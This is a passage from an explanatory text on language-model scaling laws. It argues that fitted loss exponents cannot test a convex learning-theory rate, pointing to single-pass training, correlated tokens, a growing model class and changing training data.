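A model's usefulness also depends on more than its loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers and that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

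### Why these curves do not test the convex theorem

The exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 are smaller than the 1/2 of the convex theorem, but this does not show that the theorem is wrong about language models or that they learn unusually slowly. The nonconvex loss is only one of the reasons the comparison supports neither conclusion.

Most pretraining runs use most of their data only once, so they perform stochastic approximation rather than search for w-hat. Adding tokens also means taking more gradient steps or using larger batches, so the term B/(tokens)^b combines estimation error with optimisation error, and no fit to the final loss can separate them.

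The samples aren't independent either. Tokens in the same document depend on each other, and so do documents, a fact that *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses as the basis for a training method. If the losses on any two tokens of a 1,000-token document have a correlation of 0.01, the calculation used for the bus depots shows that the document counts as about 91 independent tokens. If the documents are independent of each other, this changes the constant but not the exponent of the rate. Dependence between documents can slow the rate as well.

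The model class grows with the data, whereas the theorem keeps it fixed. Each point on a scaling curve may therefore have a different w*, in which case a slow exponent is not surprising. The histogram with five inputs approached the Bayes risk at n^(-2/7), an exponent of 0.286, even with independent samples and an exact solution. That is close to the figure of Hoffmann and colleagues, but the similarity does not imply that English has five inputs.

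Finally, the theorem assumes that the training data and the new data come from the same distribution, but developers change the training data from model to model. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's published training recipe and each year's public text collection from 2019 to 2025. Better data helped as much as using 12 times as much computing, and better recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times as much. They had to compare the models by their scores on multiple-choice questions, because models trained on different texts have no common training distribution on which to compare losses. Losses can be compared on OpenAI's fixed set of its own code, but they measure the risk under the distribution of that code, so a developer could lower that risk by raising the share of code in the training data, without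 using more data in total.
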